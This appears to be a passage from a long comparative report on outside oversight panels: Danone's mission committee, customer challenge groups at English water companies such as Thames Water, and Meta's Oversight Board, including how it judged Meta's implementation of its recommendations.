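Many commentators saw the dismissal as proof that the new status was weak. In *Affaire Danone*, Petit (2023) asks whether a listed company can pursue an ethical mission while satisfying its shareholders' financial interests. But four days after the announcement, Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin of the engineering school Mines Paris argued in *Le Monde* that it was too early to call the model a failure.

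*Governing the profit-with purpose corporation*, a later interview-based study from Mines Paris, goes further and argues that the legal form passed a stress test by stabilising Danone's social and environmental commitments while the leadership changed. The argument has some merit. Faber's aims remained after he left because they were in the articles, and the board could not delete them without asking the shareholders. The company could have dropped a chief executive's personal pledge much more quickly.

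But the survival of the aims is weak evidence that the committee protected the mission. The investors were trying to change the leadership, and removing the mission from the articles would have been a separate and conspicuous fight. A company can also keep its aims in the articles and spend less on them. Showing that the committee protected the mission would require a case where managers planned to weaken a milestone, the committee objected, and the managers changed the plan. The interviews may contain such cases, but the argument about legal robustness does not depend on them, so it provides little evidence of the committee's own influence.

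The status may even have made Danone a more attractive target for activist hedge funds. The Montpellier course pack cites research by Mark DesJardine, Rodolphe Durand and Emilio Marti on why these funds target socially responsible firms. They suggest that funds can take a public commitment as a sign that a company is spending money it could have returned to shareholders. Danone's case fits this explanation, but investors also had other complaints about the company, so this case alone cannot show whether the status played a part.

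### What researchers know about the committees

The number of mission-driven companies has grown quickly, and *Purpose-oriented oversight* (Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 2,000 in May 2025. Utopies noted in 2023 that most early adopters were small and medium-sized companies with no other duty to publish a sustainability report. For these companies, the committee's report may be the only account of their conduct that anyone outside management has examined.

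The Observatoire des sociétés à mission, which tracks these companies, counted only those whose shareholders had voted to change the articles of association. For *Le premier baromètre des sociétés à mission*, it found them through news monitoring, the companies' own association and Mines Paris, then sent them a questionnaire. This method is reasonable for counting companies but poor for finding problems, because a company has little reason to report that its committee struggled to get documents.

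Almost all the companies in KPMG's sample had a mission committee, even though the smaller ones could have had a single officer instead. This suggests companies see some value in having several members. KPMG thought a committee encouraged people to compare different points of view and judge the company's efforts more impartially.

Studies of how the committees work come mainly from Mines Paris. In *Sociétés à mission*, Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025) found that committee members review reported performance, but also question whether managers' decisions fit the company's aims and push it to look for options it had not considered. They also found that the committee does not represent stakeholders. Segrestin said in Mines Paris – PSL's *Interview with Blanche Segrestin* that companies therefore look beyond stakeholder representatives for experts, often academics.

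If this is typical, the committees have the legal rights of an auditor but mostly work as well-informed critics. That may be a good use of their time, since an academic who spends a day asking why a company has not considered different packaging probably contributes more than one who spends it checking invoices, which the verifier can do better. But the committee may have no one who answers to people who live beside a factory or work for a supplier, and an expert can misjudge what those people would accept.

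The French union confederation CFDT (2021) focuses more on representation. It describes the committee as a new body for dialogue as well as governance, and wants it to be independent while working closely with the board. The Direction générale du Trésor's official list of good practices, *Bonnes pratiques identifiées*, includes appointing the board's employee representatives to the mission committee. They would know the board and have an electoral mandate from the staff, but would have to judge decisions they had helped make.

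The Mines Paris team has followed these companies more closely than anyone, but it is not a detached observer. Segrestin and her colleagues were among the researchers whose theoretical work on the need for new legal structures preceded the law, as the 2025 slides by Levillain and colleagues recount. *The emergence of multipolar corporate governance* (Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues, 2022), a study of Danone that draws on interviews with Faber and Lamy, presents the committee as the start of a system in which people not elected by shareholders help monitor the company. It also acknowledges that research still had to establish how well such a committee would resist greenwashing and conflicts of interest.

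In *Dual Purpose Corporations and Boards Expertise*, Lévêque, Acker and colleagues (2025) compared the expertise on boards with that on mission committees. They concluded that external expertise was important, but left its effect on companies' results and the consequences of conflicts between profit and purpose to later research.

Nobody appears to have published how many verifiers' opinions were adverse or inconclusive, so readers cannot tell whether a favourable opinion is hard to get. There also appear to be no published figures on how often companies refused a committee's request for documents, and without them readers cannot tell whether the right to documents works smoothly or committees rarely use it.

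### Who chooses the aims and the members

Critics can fairly say that a mission-driven company sets its own aims and chooses who judges whether it has met them. The law does not require those aims to cover the company's most harmful activities. The paper maker could promise to support literacy, do it well and receive a favourable opinion every two years while still polluting the river. Its committee could bring up the pollution in a meeting, but would have a legal right only to documents about the literacy programme.

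Defenders can point out that a company cannot quietly change its aims, because they are in its articles, which anyone can read and which shareholders must vote to amend. The Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Portrait des sociétés à mission* (2021) argues that this commits the shareholders and puts social and environmental performance on the same level as economic performance. The first claim is stronger than the second, as Danone's shareholders and board showed within a year. A company can also choose more ambitious aims than a legislator could impose on every business. An editorial in L'Économie politique summarises a study by Pablo Maria, who finds that at best a demanding mission opens a gap between what a company does and what it has promised, so that the company has to learn and sometimes admit that it has not succeeded yet.

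This benefit depends on whether the company is willing to set a demanding mission. A committee can object to easy milestones, as Danone's can when it reviews the roadmap, but it cannot rewrite the aims in the company's articles.

The choice of members would be easier to fix. The law could let employees elect their representatives, give outside organisations the right to nominate other members, and set a single, longer term so that no member would be seeking reappointment. It could also require the company to respond in writing to the committee's report before the shareholders' meeting, and none of these changes would take decisions away from the board.

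Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a French think tank close to the Socialists, has proposed a different reform, which would oblige large companies to adopt a mission and to present and discuss it at the annual meeting. This would cover companies that now avoid the status, including some whose documents critics most want to see. But a company forced to adopt a mission would have an incentive to choose undemanding aims, so there would be more need for rules on the mission's content and the choice of committee members.

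## Panels whose reports a regulator uses: English water companies

Ofwat, the regulator that limits what water companies in England and Wales can charge, read reports from panels at those companies. This gave the panels a more powerful reader than a French mission committee has. The committee reports to shareholders, who may not want to act on its findings.

Customers cannot change their water supplier, because each company has a monopoly in its region. The regulator, Ofwat, therefore reviews the companies' business plans every five years and sets their prices, spending allowances and performance targets. For the 2014 and 2019 reviews, Ofwat required each company to have a customer challenge group, a panel that examined how well the company had consulted its customers and how far its plan reflected their views.

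Ofwat announced the groups in August 2011, partly because companies had got used to writing their plans to suit the regulator. A government review that year found that companies were losing "ownership" of their plans because they wrote whatever they thought Ofwat would accept (Heims and Lodge, *Innovation through customer engagement and negotiated settlements in water regulation*, 2016). Ofwat hoped a group of outsiders would turn each company's attention back to its customers.

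### From terms of reference to Ofwat's decision

Each company set up its own group, and Ofwat outlined the groups' task. By 2019 the task was to challenge the company and give Ofwat independent assurance about the company's customer research and how it used the results. Ofwat expected the groups to report any unresolved challenges. It did not expect them to endorse the companies' plans or stand in for customers, according to *Lessons Learned from the 2019 Price Review* (2020) by the Consumer Council for Water (CCW), the official body that represents water customers.

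The company then found a chair. In 2014 some companies chose a senior representative of CCW, while others advertised the post and interviewed candidates. Members came from CCW, the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, local councils, businesses and charities. For 2019 Ofwat said the chair must be independent of any particular interest, and recommended adding a member from a debt advice organisation.

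Members commented on the company's survey questions, watched research sessions with customers and read parts of the draft plan. This let them get a misleading question changed before anyone answered it, which an auditor who arrives at the end cannot do. But drafts often came late. One member told CCW that the group had very little time for the parts the company developed last, especially the performance targets and the payments attached to them.

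The challenge log is the most useful part for an outsider. It is a running list of the group's questions and objections, with the company's replies and the progress of each. Like the whale panel's list of recommendations, a log can contain many trivial items, but it also shows which objections the company never resolved. CCW encouraged every group to keep one. In 2019 some groups were reluctant to include an accurate log, so CCW pressed them and kept its own records. The Affinity Water Customer Challenge Group's *CCG Business Plan Report* includes the log and details of the documents the group received in an appendix, so readers can see the basis for the group's opinion.

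The group sent its report to Ofwat, which treated it as one piece of evidence in assessing the plan. *PR19 customer engagement* (Loveday 2017) reports that Ofwat's chief executive, Cathryn Ross, told a seminar in 2017 that companies asking for extra allowances because of their unusual costs should show that customers supported them. She also stressed how much companies could gain by consulting customers well. This gave companies a financial reason to listen to their groups, but also to prefer friendly ones.

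### Thames Water's group

Thames Water, which serves London and much of the surrounding region, set up its Customer Challenge Group in 2012. The group had about 16 members by 2018 and had met 40 times since 2015, not counting 30 meetings of its two subgroups, according to *CCG response to Ofwat*, its report on the company's plan for 2020 to 2025. The group published minutes and a yearly report on the company's performance, and it met without Thames staff for part of some meetings.

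Group members watched at least one customer session in each of Thames's research programmes for the plan. Thames collected the findings in *What Customers Want*, and the group checked it message by message. A second document linked the findings to costed proposals, so the group could trace a customer's wish from the research to the plan.

The group credits Thames with raising its targets for reducing leaks and replacing lead pipes. The summary of the group's report does not give the earlier targets, so readers cannot tell from it how much either one changed. Ofwat set a target of cutting leakage by 15% in that review, so Thames would probably have had to raise its leakage target even without the group. Members still wanted to know how Thames would go beyond its target for 2025, and whether customers would find halving leakage by 2050 too slow.

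The group had a clearer effect on social media. Thames overhauled how it handled customers' messages and, after the group intervened, began covering them around the clock. This changed how the company operated, though it was much less expensive than replacing pipes.

The group had less success with bills. In May 2017 Thames asked customers about several possible bill levels. Members wanted the research to include an option with higher bills and better service, but Thames was unwilling. They also complained that customers were told too little about the service they would get for each bill. Thames later showed customers five combinations of bills and service, but the log still listed both objections as unresolved in 2018. Ofwat could see from the log that the research had a gap, which the percentages alone would not have shown.

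In the final test, 67% of customers found the plan for 2020 to 2025 acceptable and 68% found it affordable. Thames had asked customers what levels it should reach before going ahead, and they had set thresholds of 63% and 62%. The group called this an important part of showing that customers were committed to the plan. That seems generous, because about a third of customers did not find the plan acceptable. In summer 2019, CCW surveyed customers about Ofwat's draft decisions, which cut many companies' bills. On average, 84% of informed customers of water and sewerage companies found those decisions acceptable. The surveys differed, but the comparison suggests that Thames's thresholds were not very demanding.

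The group was less satisfied with the professional checks on the plan. KPMG and PwC briefed members on their assurance work, and the group thought the process robust overall. But members were "concerned and disappointed" that the checks on performance targets and related payments covered only 15 of 53 measures, chosen according to the risk to Thames and its customers. Members acknowledged that they could not comment in any depth on the company's detailed models. The group gave assurance on research it had watched, but for most of the figures it had to rely on assurers the company paid.

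Overall, the group told Ofwat that Thames had listened, and that its plan "now seems designed to deliver against its customers' wants and needs". In January 2019 Ofwat put the plan in its lowest category, "significant scrutiny", along with three other companies' plans. These judgements are compatible, because Ofwat assessed the whole plan, including costs and financing, and the group had concentrated on customer research. Still, Ofwat's decision would have surprised anyone who read only the group's summary.

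### Independence from the company

Thames recruited the group's chair in 2015 through a competition. The chair and the independent members invoiced the company, which also paid some charities a day rate or expenses. Thames paid and managed the group's one-person secretariat, although the chair helped to recruit new staff for it. The group had no intermediary between it and the company, whereas IUCN had filled that role for the Sakhalin panel.

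Many group members were uneasy about such arrangements. CCW's *Customer Challenge Group process* (2014), which drew on interviews with 61 chairs, members and company staff, found a general concern among members that the chairs were not as independent of the companies as they might have been. The companies replied with examples of uncomfortable challenges, which show that the chairs sometimes disagreed with them but not how many criticisms the chairs kept to themselves.

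Chairs from CCW knew the industry well, but they could not speak for CCW while chairing a neutral group, and some of their CCW colleagues felt less free to challenge the company in their presence.

After the 2019 review, CCW warned that companies tended to set the agenda, so a group could spend its time on minor issues. It also found that some groups had played down disagreements to appear united. A regulator deciding whether to trust a plan would want to know if two of the 15 members thought it was a bad one.

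The groups also lacked information about other companies. Several companies did not allow their groups to share what they knew, and non-disclosure agreements stopped people who sat on more than one group from making their own comparisons, according to CCW's *Future consumer representation models* (2021). Members could see that a target was higher than last year's but often could not tell whether it was less ambitious than other companies' targets.

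CCW proposed paying for local panels from a central fund and adding a central group to compare all the plans. It also wanted the local panels to report a month after the companies submitted their plans, so that the panels could catch any last-minute changes. CCW would have sat on both the local panels and the central group, so the proposal would have expanded its own role. But central funding and a later deadline would have helped the panels regardless of who sat on them.

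### How Ofwat judged the groups

In 2014 many groups believed they had greatly improved their companies' plans, and some thought they had helped to lower prices. But according to Heims and Lodge, Ofwat's first assessment of the 18 plans disputed the strength of the evidence in nine of them that companies had engaged customers satisfactorily. Ofwat then asked for clearer evidence, and people on the groups and in the companies felt they had done a lot of work for nothing. Ofwat concluded that some groups did not have enough independence or expertise, and largely thought the groups had not been "tough enough".

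Nine out of 18 does not exactly measure how often Ofwat and the groups disagreed, because a group could itself have reported weaknesses in the research. Ofwat was also partly to blame, because it gave the groups little detailed guidance once they had started and could not reasonably expect them to answer questions it had not asked. It had given so little guidance because it wanted the companies to take responsibility for the process.

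In Scotland, the water regulator guided its customer panel more closely. In 2011 the regulator, the publicly owned company Scottish Water and a consumer body agreed to create a Customer Forum. The regulator and the consumer body nominated its members. A year later, the regulator invited the Forum to try to agree the whole business plan with the company. The regulator sent members 22 short notes with technical background and advice, and expected any agreement to follow them unless there was a good reason not to.

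The Forum and Scottish Water agreed in February 2014 that average charges would rise by less than consumer prices until 2021. According to people involved, this was a tougher limit than the regulator had originally thought feasible. The regulator accepted the negotiated plan in full in its draft decision. But it oversaw one public company, whereas Ofwat oversaw 18, mostly private, and would have needed many more staff to write notes for each. Heims and Lodge also emphasise that regulators kept a pivotal role in setting prices in both systems, so the Scottish Forum was negotiating within limits it had not set.

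For the 2019 review, Ofwat said it would give more weight to a group's views if it had assurance about how the group appointed and paid its members. CCW could not establish how far Ofwat had checked this, or how the groups' reports had affected its decisions. Of the 33 members who answered a CCW survey, 75% rated the process four or five out of five. But several doubted that Ofwat valued their work, and one had the impression that Ofwat did not trust the groups at all.

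Ofwat expected companies to respond to their groups but didn't explain how it used the groups' reports, so members could not learn which parts had been useful. This is the main weakness of relying on a powerful regulator to use a panel's reports. Requiring Ofwat to respond to the groups would have been as valuable as requiring the companies to.

### Voluntary groups for the 2024 review

In *PR24 and beyond: Reflecting customer preferences in future price reviews* (2020), Ofwat began to reconsider how it used evidence from customers. It later decided to let companies design their own arrangements and no longer required them to have a group. Some companies had found the 2019 process onerous, and preparing documents for the group had become a major task in itself. These companies and some of the groups' chairs had also noticed that Ofwat assessed customer research itself instead of relying on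 the groups' assurance.

Ofwat replaced the requirement with standards, such as independence and accountability of the company's board, according to its *Customer engagement policy for PR24*. It first proposed these as "minimum standards" but published them in February 2022 as "expectations". All but one company still chose to have a group, and the other appointed a single expert.

For CCW's *Review of Independent Challenge Groups in the water sector* (2024), the consultancy Indepen interviewed the chairs and company staff, and examined what happened without the requirement. All the company representatives said their group had added value to the plan or to the board's scrutiny of it, and just over half the chairs thought their challenge had been very effective. One company representative said the group asked questions the company did not get from customers or regulators. Indepen promised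 interviewees anonymity, which encouraged them to speak openly but means readers cannot trace their examples to particular plans.

The review also describes how companies could respond to challenges they did not like. One company stopped engaging with its group in May 2023, after members had reviewed the draft plan. Another decided not to publish its group's report on the plan, although it had published earlier reports. One chair held back some challenges for fear that the company would scrap the group. In the first stage of its work, Indepen had examined 15 sets of terms of reference, and only one mentioned taking a dispute to the company's board. Some groups later revised their terms.

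Ofwat expected boards to listen to customer challenge, which led to more contact between boards and many of the groups. Some companies used their freedom to give groups more strategic work, such as advising on how to persuade customers to use less water. Indepen concluded that Ofwat should require groups again but leave their design fairly open. It wanted every group to have an independent chair, work continuously instead of only before a price review, and publish an annual report with its challenge log.

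The case for requiring companies to keep a group is strong, because a requirement would matter most at companies that want little scrutiny. A company that welcomes criticism will probably keep a good group anyway. But a requirement would not by itself make Ofwat use the groups' reports. After the 2024 review, CCW again found little explanation of how Ofwat had assessed the quality of customer challenge.

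Ofwat also required companies to hold meetings called "Your water, your say" that anyone could attend. Each company had to report whether it had changed its plan in response to an issue raised at the first meeting, and why. This requirement came close to a duty to respond. But the meetings reached only a small fraction of customers and tended to attract campaigners, and nobody there had spent months reading the company's research.

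### Ofgem's two layers of groups

Ofgem, the energy regulator, handled comparison between companies better. For its price reviews of the early 2020s, companies running local electricity networks set up customer engagement groups, and transmission companies had similar user groups. Ofgem itself appointed a central challenge group, which examined the plans of different companies and reported to the regulator. Its members could see when one company asked for much more money than another to do similar work. The local groups were less separate from the small circle of people in the water industry. Utility Week reported that Jeff Halliwell chaired Electricity North West's group while he also chaired Anglian Water's.

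### Sewage and debt

The groups' favourable reports seem at odds with the industry's later reputation. Since about 2021, companies have faced public anger over sewage in rivers and the sea, and over the debt some of them built up while paying dividends. Whether a customer challenge group could have given an early warning depends on the problem.

Some of the sewage problem was hidden. In 2019 Ofwat penalised Southern Water for failings at its sewage works and for deliberately misreporting their performance over several years. A group that read every draft of Southern's plan would have had little chance of discovering the misreporting, since the company was deceiving its regulators too. Even honest companies often lacked good data, because many of the overflows that release sewage during storms had no monitors in 2018. Companies only finished installing them at the end of 2023.

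A group could more easily have asked whether the company was spending enough to maintain its pipes and treatment works. In 2020 CCW pointed out that neither the business plans nor Ofwat's decisions showed this spending explicitly, so it was hard to check whether it was adequate. Any group could have put the question in its challenge log, and would hardly have needed engineering expertise to do so. Thames's group came fairly close to raising it when it asked the company to offer customers higher bills for better service.

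The debt, by contrast, was in the companies' published accounts. Thames's group, which had a subgroup for the business plan and finance, told Ofwat in 2018 that the company's actions on dividends and its ratio of debt to equity "seem authentic". By 2023 there was serious public doubt that Thames could carry its debts. In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million for breaking rules on sewage and dividends. Thames paid those dividends after the group wrote its report, so its members could not have known about them. But they had judged whether the managers were sincere, when it was more important to ask whether the company could cope if borrowing became more expensive.

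Citizens Advice's *Water companies’ use of customer engagement in their PR19 redetermination statements* argues that customer research can identify what people need and justify particular investments, but is much less useful for judging the right return for investors. The charity was concerned that some companies had used customer evidence to argue about fair returns when they appealed against Ofwat's 2019 decisions. Members of a group therefore had good reason to limit what they approved, because a company could use their approval in an argument they had never considered.

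The groups deserve little of the blame for this. Ofwat and the Environment Agency did not prevent the problems either, even though they had legal powers, full-time staff and data from every company. The groups could have been more useful if Ofwat had asked them about maintenance and financial resilience and given them a specialist. Otherwise, they should have told readers clearly that they had not assessed the company's finances.

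### Replacing Ofwat

The government set up an Independent Water Commission, which called for evidence on the regulators, price controls and customer protection. In July 2025 the commission recommended replacing Ofwat with a single water regulator that would also take over the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the Environment Agency's work on water companies. The new regulator would supervise each company more closely and rely less on comparing them all by a common formula. The commission also wanted to turn CCW into an ombudsman for complaints and move its customer advocacy to Citizens Advice. The government has said it will abolish Ofwat.

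A panel that follows a single company would be more useful to a regulator whose staff do the same. The panel could tell those staff which of the company's promises to check, and the staff could tell the panel how the company compared with others. CCW's advocacy role also matters, because its representatives sat on the groups without being paid by the companies and kept records when others would not. If Citizens Advice takes over this work, it will need enough people to fill those seats.

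Companies must also follow a newer rule on involving consumers in their decisions. Cambridge Water has made one of its non-executive directors a consumer champion, who meets the chair of its challenge group every quarter. The group's chair also attends a board meeting at least once a year to discuss how well the company involves consumers. CCW found in *Water consumer engagement and accountability* (2025) that customers have asked for a way to hold companies to account themselves. The chair can speak for customers at the board meeting, but the company still decides how to respond.

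## A panel with some binding decisions: Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike the English water companies, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets a panel make some decisions for it. It has promised to obey the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, when the Board rules that a particular post must stay up or come down. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems, and Meta must respond publicly but can refuse them.

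Facebook, as Meta was called until 2021, announced the Board in 2018. The company was then under attack over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its failure to deal with hate speech in Myanmar. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, says people inside the company accepted that executives should not make such important decisions on their own.

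### The charter, the trust and the members

Facebook (2019) set out the Board's powers in a charter. The company promised to carry out the Board's rulings on posts promptly. If the Board asked, the company would also apply a ruling to other copies of the same post, as far as technically and operationally feasible.

The Board's decisions are binding in the sense that Meta has promised to follow them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the Board exists only as long as Meta wants it to. According to the Board, Meta has kept its promise so far. But Meta has no creditor to hold it to that promise, whereas Sakhalin Energy's duties to the whale panel were part of a loan agreement.

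The Board's money is better protected than that of the whale panel, whose budget Sakhalin Energy could cut from one year to the next. Facebook put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and later added $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trust also reviews the Board's annual budget, runs its payroll, and formally appoints and removes members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, according to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019).

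Meta kept more influence over who joins. Facebook chose a small group of first members, who helped select others, and the Board was then supposed to lead the selection of new members. But the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024) says that Meta still had "an active role in the screening and selection".

The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). They are experts from around the world, and nobody elects them to represent users. Users take part by appealing against Meta's decisions or commenting on the cases the Board selects.

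### One case, from appeal to reply

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms to raise awareness of the disease. Some showed bare nipples. Instagram's rules allowed this, but an automated system removed the post. The user appealed, and the Board picked the case as one of its first.

Facebook then restored the post, admitted its mistake and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board reviewed the case anyway. In cases like this, a panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, considers statements from the user and the company along with public comments. A majority of the whole Board must then approve the decision.

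In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal and published its reasons. It also recommended that Facebook improve its detection of images with text on them, because the system had missed the words that made the post's purpose clear.

Facebook then had 30 days to reply to the board's recommendations, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. The limit is now 60 days. In February, Facebook (2021) gave a single response to the recommendations from the first rulings. It refused one, which would have softened its enforcement against COVID-19 misinformation, and was still studying five others.

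Facebook later introduced a new classifier, a program that sorts posts automatically, to recognise breast cancer content. The Board's ruling had changed nothing for the user, whose post was already back up, but over 28 days in 2023 the classifier sent about 1,000 additional posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. That is a small number for Instagram, though far more than the one post the Board had ruled on.

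Nearly half of the Board's decisions in 2024 (31 of 65) were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision on a post after the Board selects it. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals that year, or about 8,600 for every decision. Almost everyone who appeals therefore gets no ruling, and can benefit only if a Board recommendation changes how Meta treats other posts.

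Some of the Board's recommendations affect many users. For example, since early 2025, Meta has let users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started it in three months, and most finished.

### What counts as implemented

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. A committee of its members tracks what Meta does about each recommendation, using public information and Meta's internal data. The latest full breakdown dates from 18 August 2025.

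| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 72 | 23% |

Four months later, the Oversight Board wrote in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, but the table does not support that figure. Published evidence shows that Meta fully or partly implemented 34%, and adding the cases that rest on Meta's word brings the share to 49%. The share reaches about 75% only if it includes work that Meta had not finished. The annual report's wording was more careful, describing 74% as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does, although the report's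 own table adds up to 77%.

Meta's figure is looser still, because it includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to study and may later reject. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta also uses the label "complete" for recommendations it has carried out only in part.

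In 2023 the Board asked Meta to create a framework for judging the company's own work during elections and to report the results publicly. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had implemented this. The Board called the announcement a positive step but said it had not yet seen the framework in use.

In October 2026 Meta wrongly took down an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) responded that Meta often published how many accounts it removed or advertisements it stored, but still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked. Outsiders needed those measures most, and Meta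 had reported the Board's recommendation as implemented without publishing them.

As with the whale panel, a total also gives minor requests the same weight as major ones. One of the Board's most important successes concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word for people the company classed as dangerous, and it led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other word. After an opinion from the Board in 2024, Meta ended the blanket ban. Outsiders can trace this change in the company's conduct to a dated recommendation.

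The effect on users is harder to measure. The Board found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose 19.5% after the change. But it compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and news from the Middle East could easily have caused some of the increase.

### Cross-check and Meta's candour

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives prominent users' posts extra review before the company removes them. It is meant to prevent embarrassing mistakes, but a harmful post can stay up while it waits for review.

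The Board asked about the programme in early 2021, while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. It recommended that Facebook explain publicly how cross-check worked. Facebook replied that June that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. In September the *Wall Street Journal*, drawing on internal documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some of them had been able to break the rules without the usual consequences.

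The next month, the Board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about cross-check. Facebook conceded that it should not have described the number of decisions as small, and asked the Board for an opinion on the programme.

Board members had known about cross-check for months before a whistleblower's documents revealed its scale, although the Board's five-year review credits the whistleblower with revealing that it existed. The members had asked a good question and received a misleading answer, which they had no way to check. A French mission committee could at least have demanded the records, if they were relevant to its company's mission.

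The Board published its opinion in December 2022, with 32 recommendations. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. The company changed how it drew up, audited and monitored the list of people who qualified for extra review, and worked through a backlog that had left some offending posts online for weeks or months.

Meta later told the Board that, for 90% of review tasks, resolution time had fallen by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes the other 10% of tasks, which may include the longest delays.

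The Board still does not know enough about the cross-check list. In October 2026, its co-chairs said it was unclear why Meta had not included the No Kings accounts in cross-check, which should have ensured that a person reviewed them before any removal.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules on immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of violation unless a user reported them. The announcement surprised the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Michael McConnell, a Board co-chair speaking only for himself, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like "buckling to political pressure".

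The Board can issue an opinion on a general policy only when Meta requests one, so members had to use their existing cases to question Meta about the new rules. They delayed four of those cases to do so.

One case, open since August 2024, concerned a video of a trans woman in a women's bathroom and another of a trans athlete winning a race. In April 2025 a majority of the Board agreed with Meta that both could stay up. In the same decision, the Board criticised Meta's "hastily announced" changes to its hate speech policy (Engadget, *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*). It asked Meta to assess the harm to LGBTQ people, report on its progress every six months, and remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules.

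These were reasonable requests, but they came three months after the new rules. The binding part of the decision covered two videos that Meta had already decided to leave up. The Board could only give advice on the policy, which affected billions of posts.

Meta did consult the Board about a later stage of replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. In November 2025, it asked for an opinion on expanding the system outside the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Board's March 2026 reply. The Board advised Meta to exclude, or treat with great caution, countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts or upcoming major elections. It also doubted that the system could be Meta's main answer to misinformation, because notes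 appeared late and too few reached users. Posts that received notes faced no penalty and lost no reach.

The Board did not tell Meta to stop the expansion. In September 2026 its co-chairs commented on Meta's plan to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries, so the expansion was going ahead.

### Money and mandate after 2026

The trust protects only the money Meta has already paid in. Every few years Meta decides whether to add more, which gives the Board a reason to stay on good terms with Meta before each decision.

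In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's 2026 budget significantly, planned further cuts, and was sending it fewer cases and policy questions. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that Meta would prefer not to end all funding.

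The next month, Meta added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Co-chair Carozza said the company had also renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. The new payment is less than half the $30 million that the Board's annual report describes as a single payment in 2024. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, a Reuters story, gives a higher figure for the 2024 commitment, at least $30 million a year for three years.

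In 2026 the Board's work expanded to include a pilot in which it reviews Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, which users have long complained about. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the first review raised "due process concerns".

The Board would also like to work for other companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta. But Meta had so far declined to go ahead with this, according to an Engadget report quoted in GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

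### Posts inside, products outside

Supporters of the Board can point out that it publishes reasons for its decisions, whereas Meta used to remove posts with little or no public explanation. The Board judges Meta's decisions against both the company's own rules and international human rights law, so Meta cannot win a case just by changing its rules. Because Meta must reply to every recommendation, campaigners can quote its refusals back to it.

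The Board has also prompted an outside investigation that it could not have done itself by reading appeals. After a case about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it recommended an independent study of bias in Facebook's moderation. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which found that Facebook's moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Meta said it would hire more moderators who understood the relevant dialects.

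Critics object that the Board's work is peripheral to Meta's business. Meta decides how its systems rank posts, which products to build, how many moderators to employ and whether to have fact-checkers. These choices affect far more people than any ruling on a post. A user can appeal when Meta removes a photograph, but not when an algorithm shows it to very few people.

This criticism is largely right. The Board can comment on design, and it has examined how the Community Notes algorithm might misread a country's political divisions, but Meta had asked for that opinion. The Board itself says that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like" and that it has improved only a limited number of products. Its advice on a rule can matter a great deal, as it did with "shaheed", but it can do little when Meta's leaders have already made up their minds, as they had with the changes of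 January 2025.

### What AI companies could copy

The Board has pressed Meta on its handling of AI content for several years. It recommended labelling AI-made content, and Meta introduced labels in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items and clicked the labels on about 6 million, fewer than 2%. In September 2026 the Board asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

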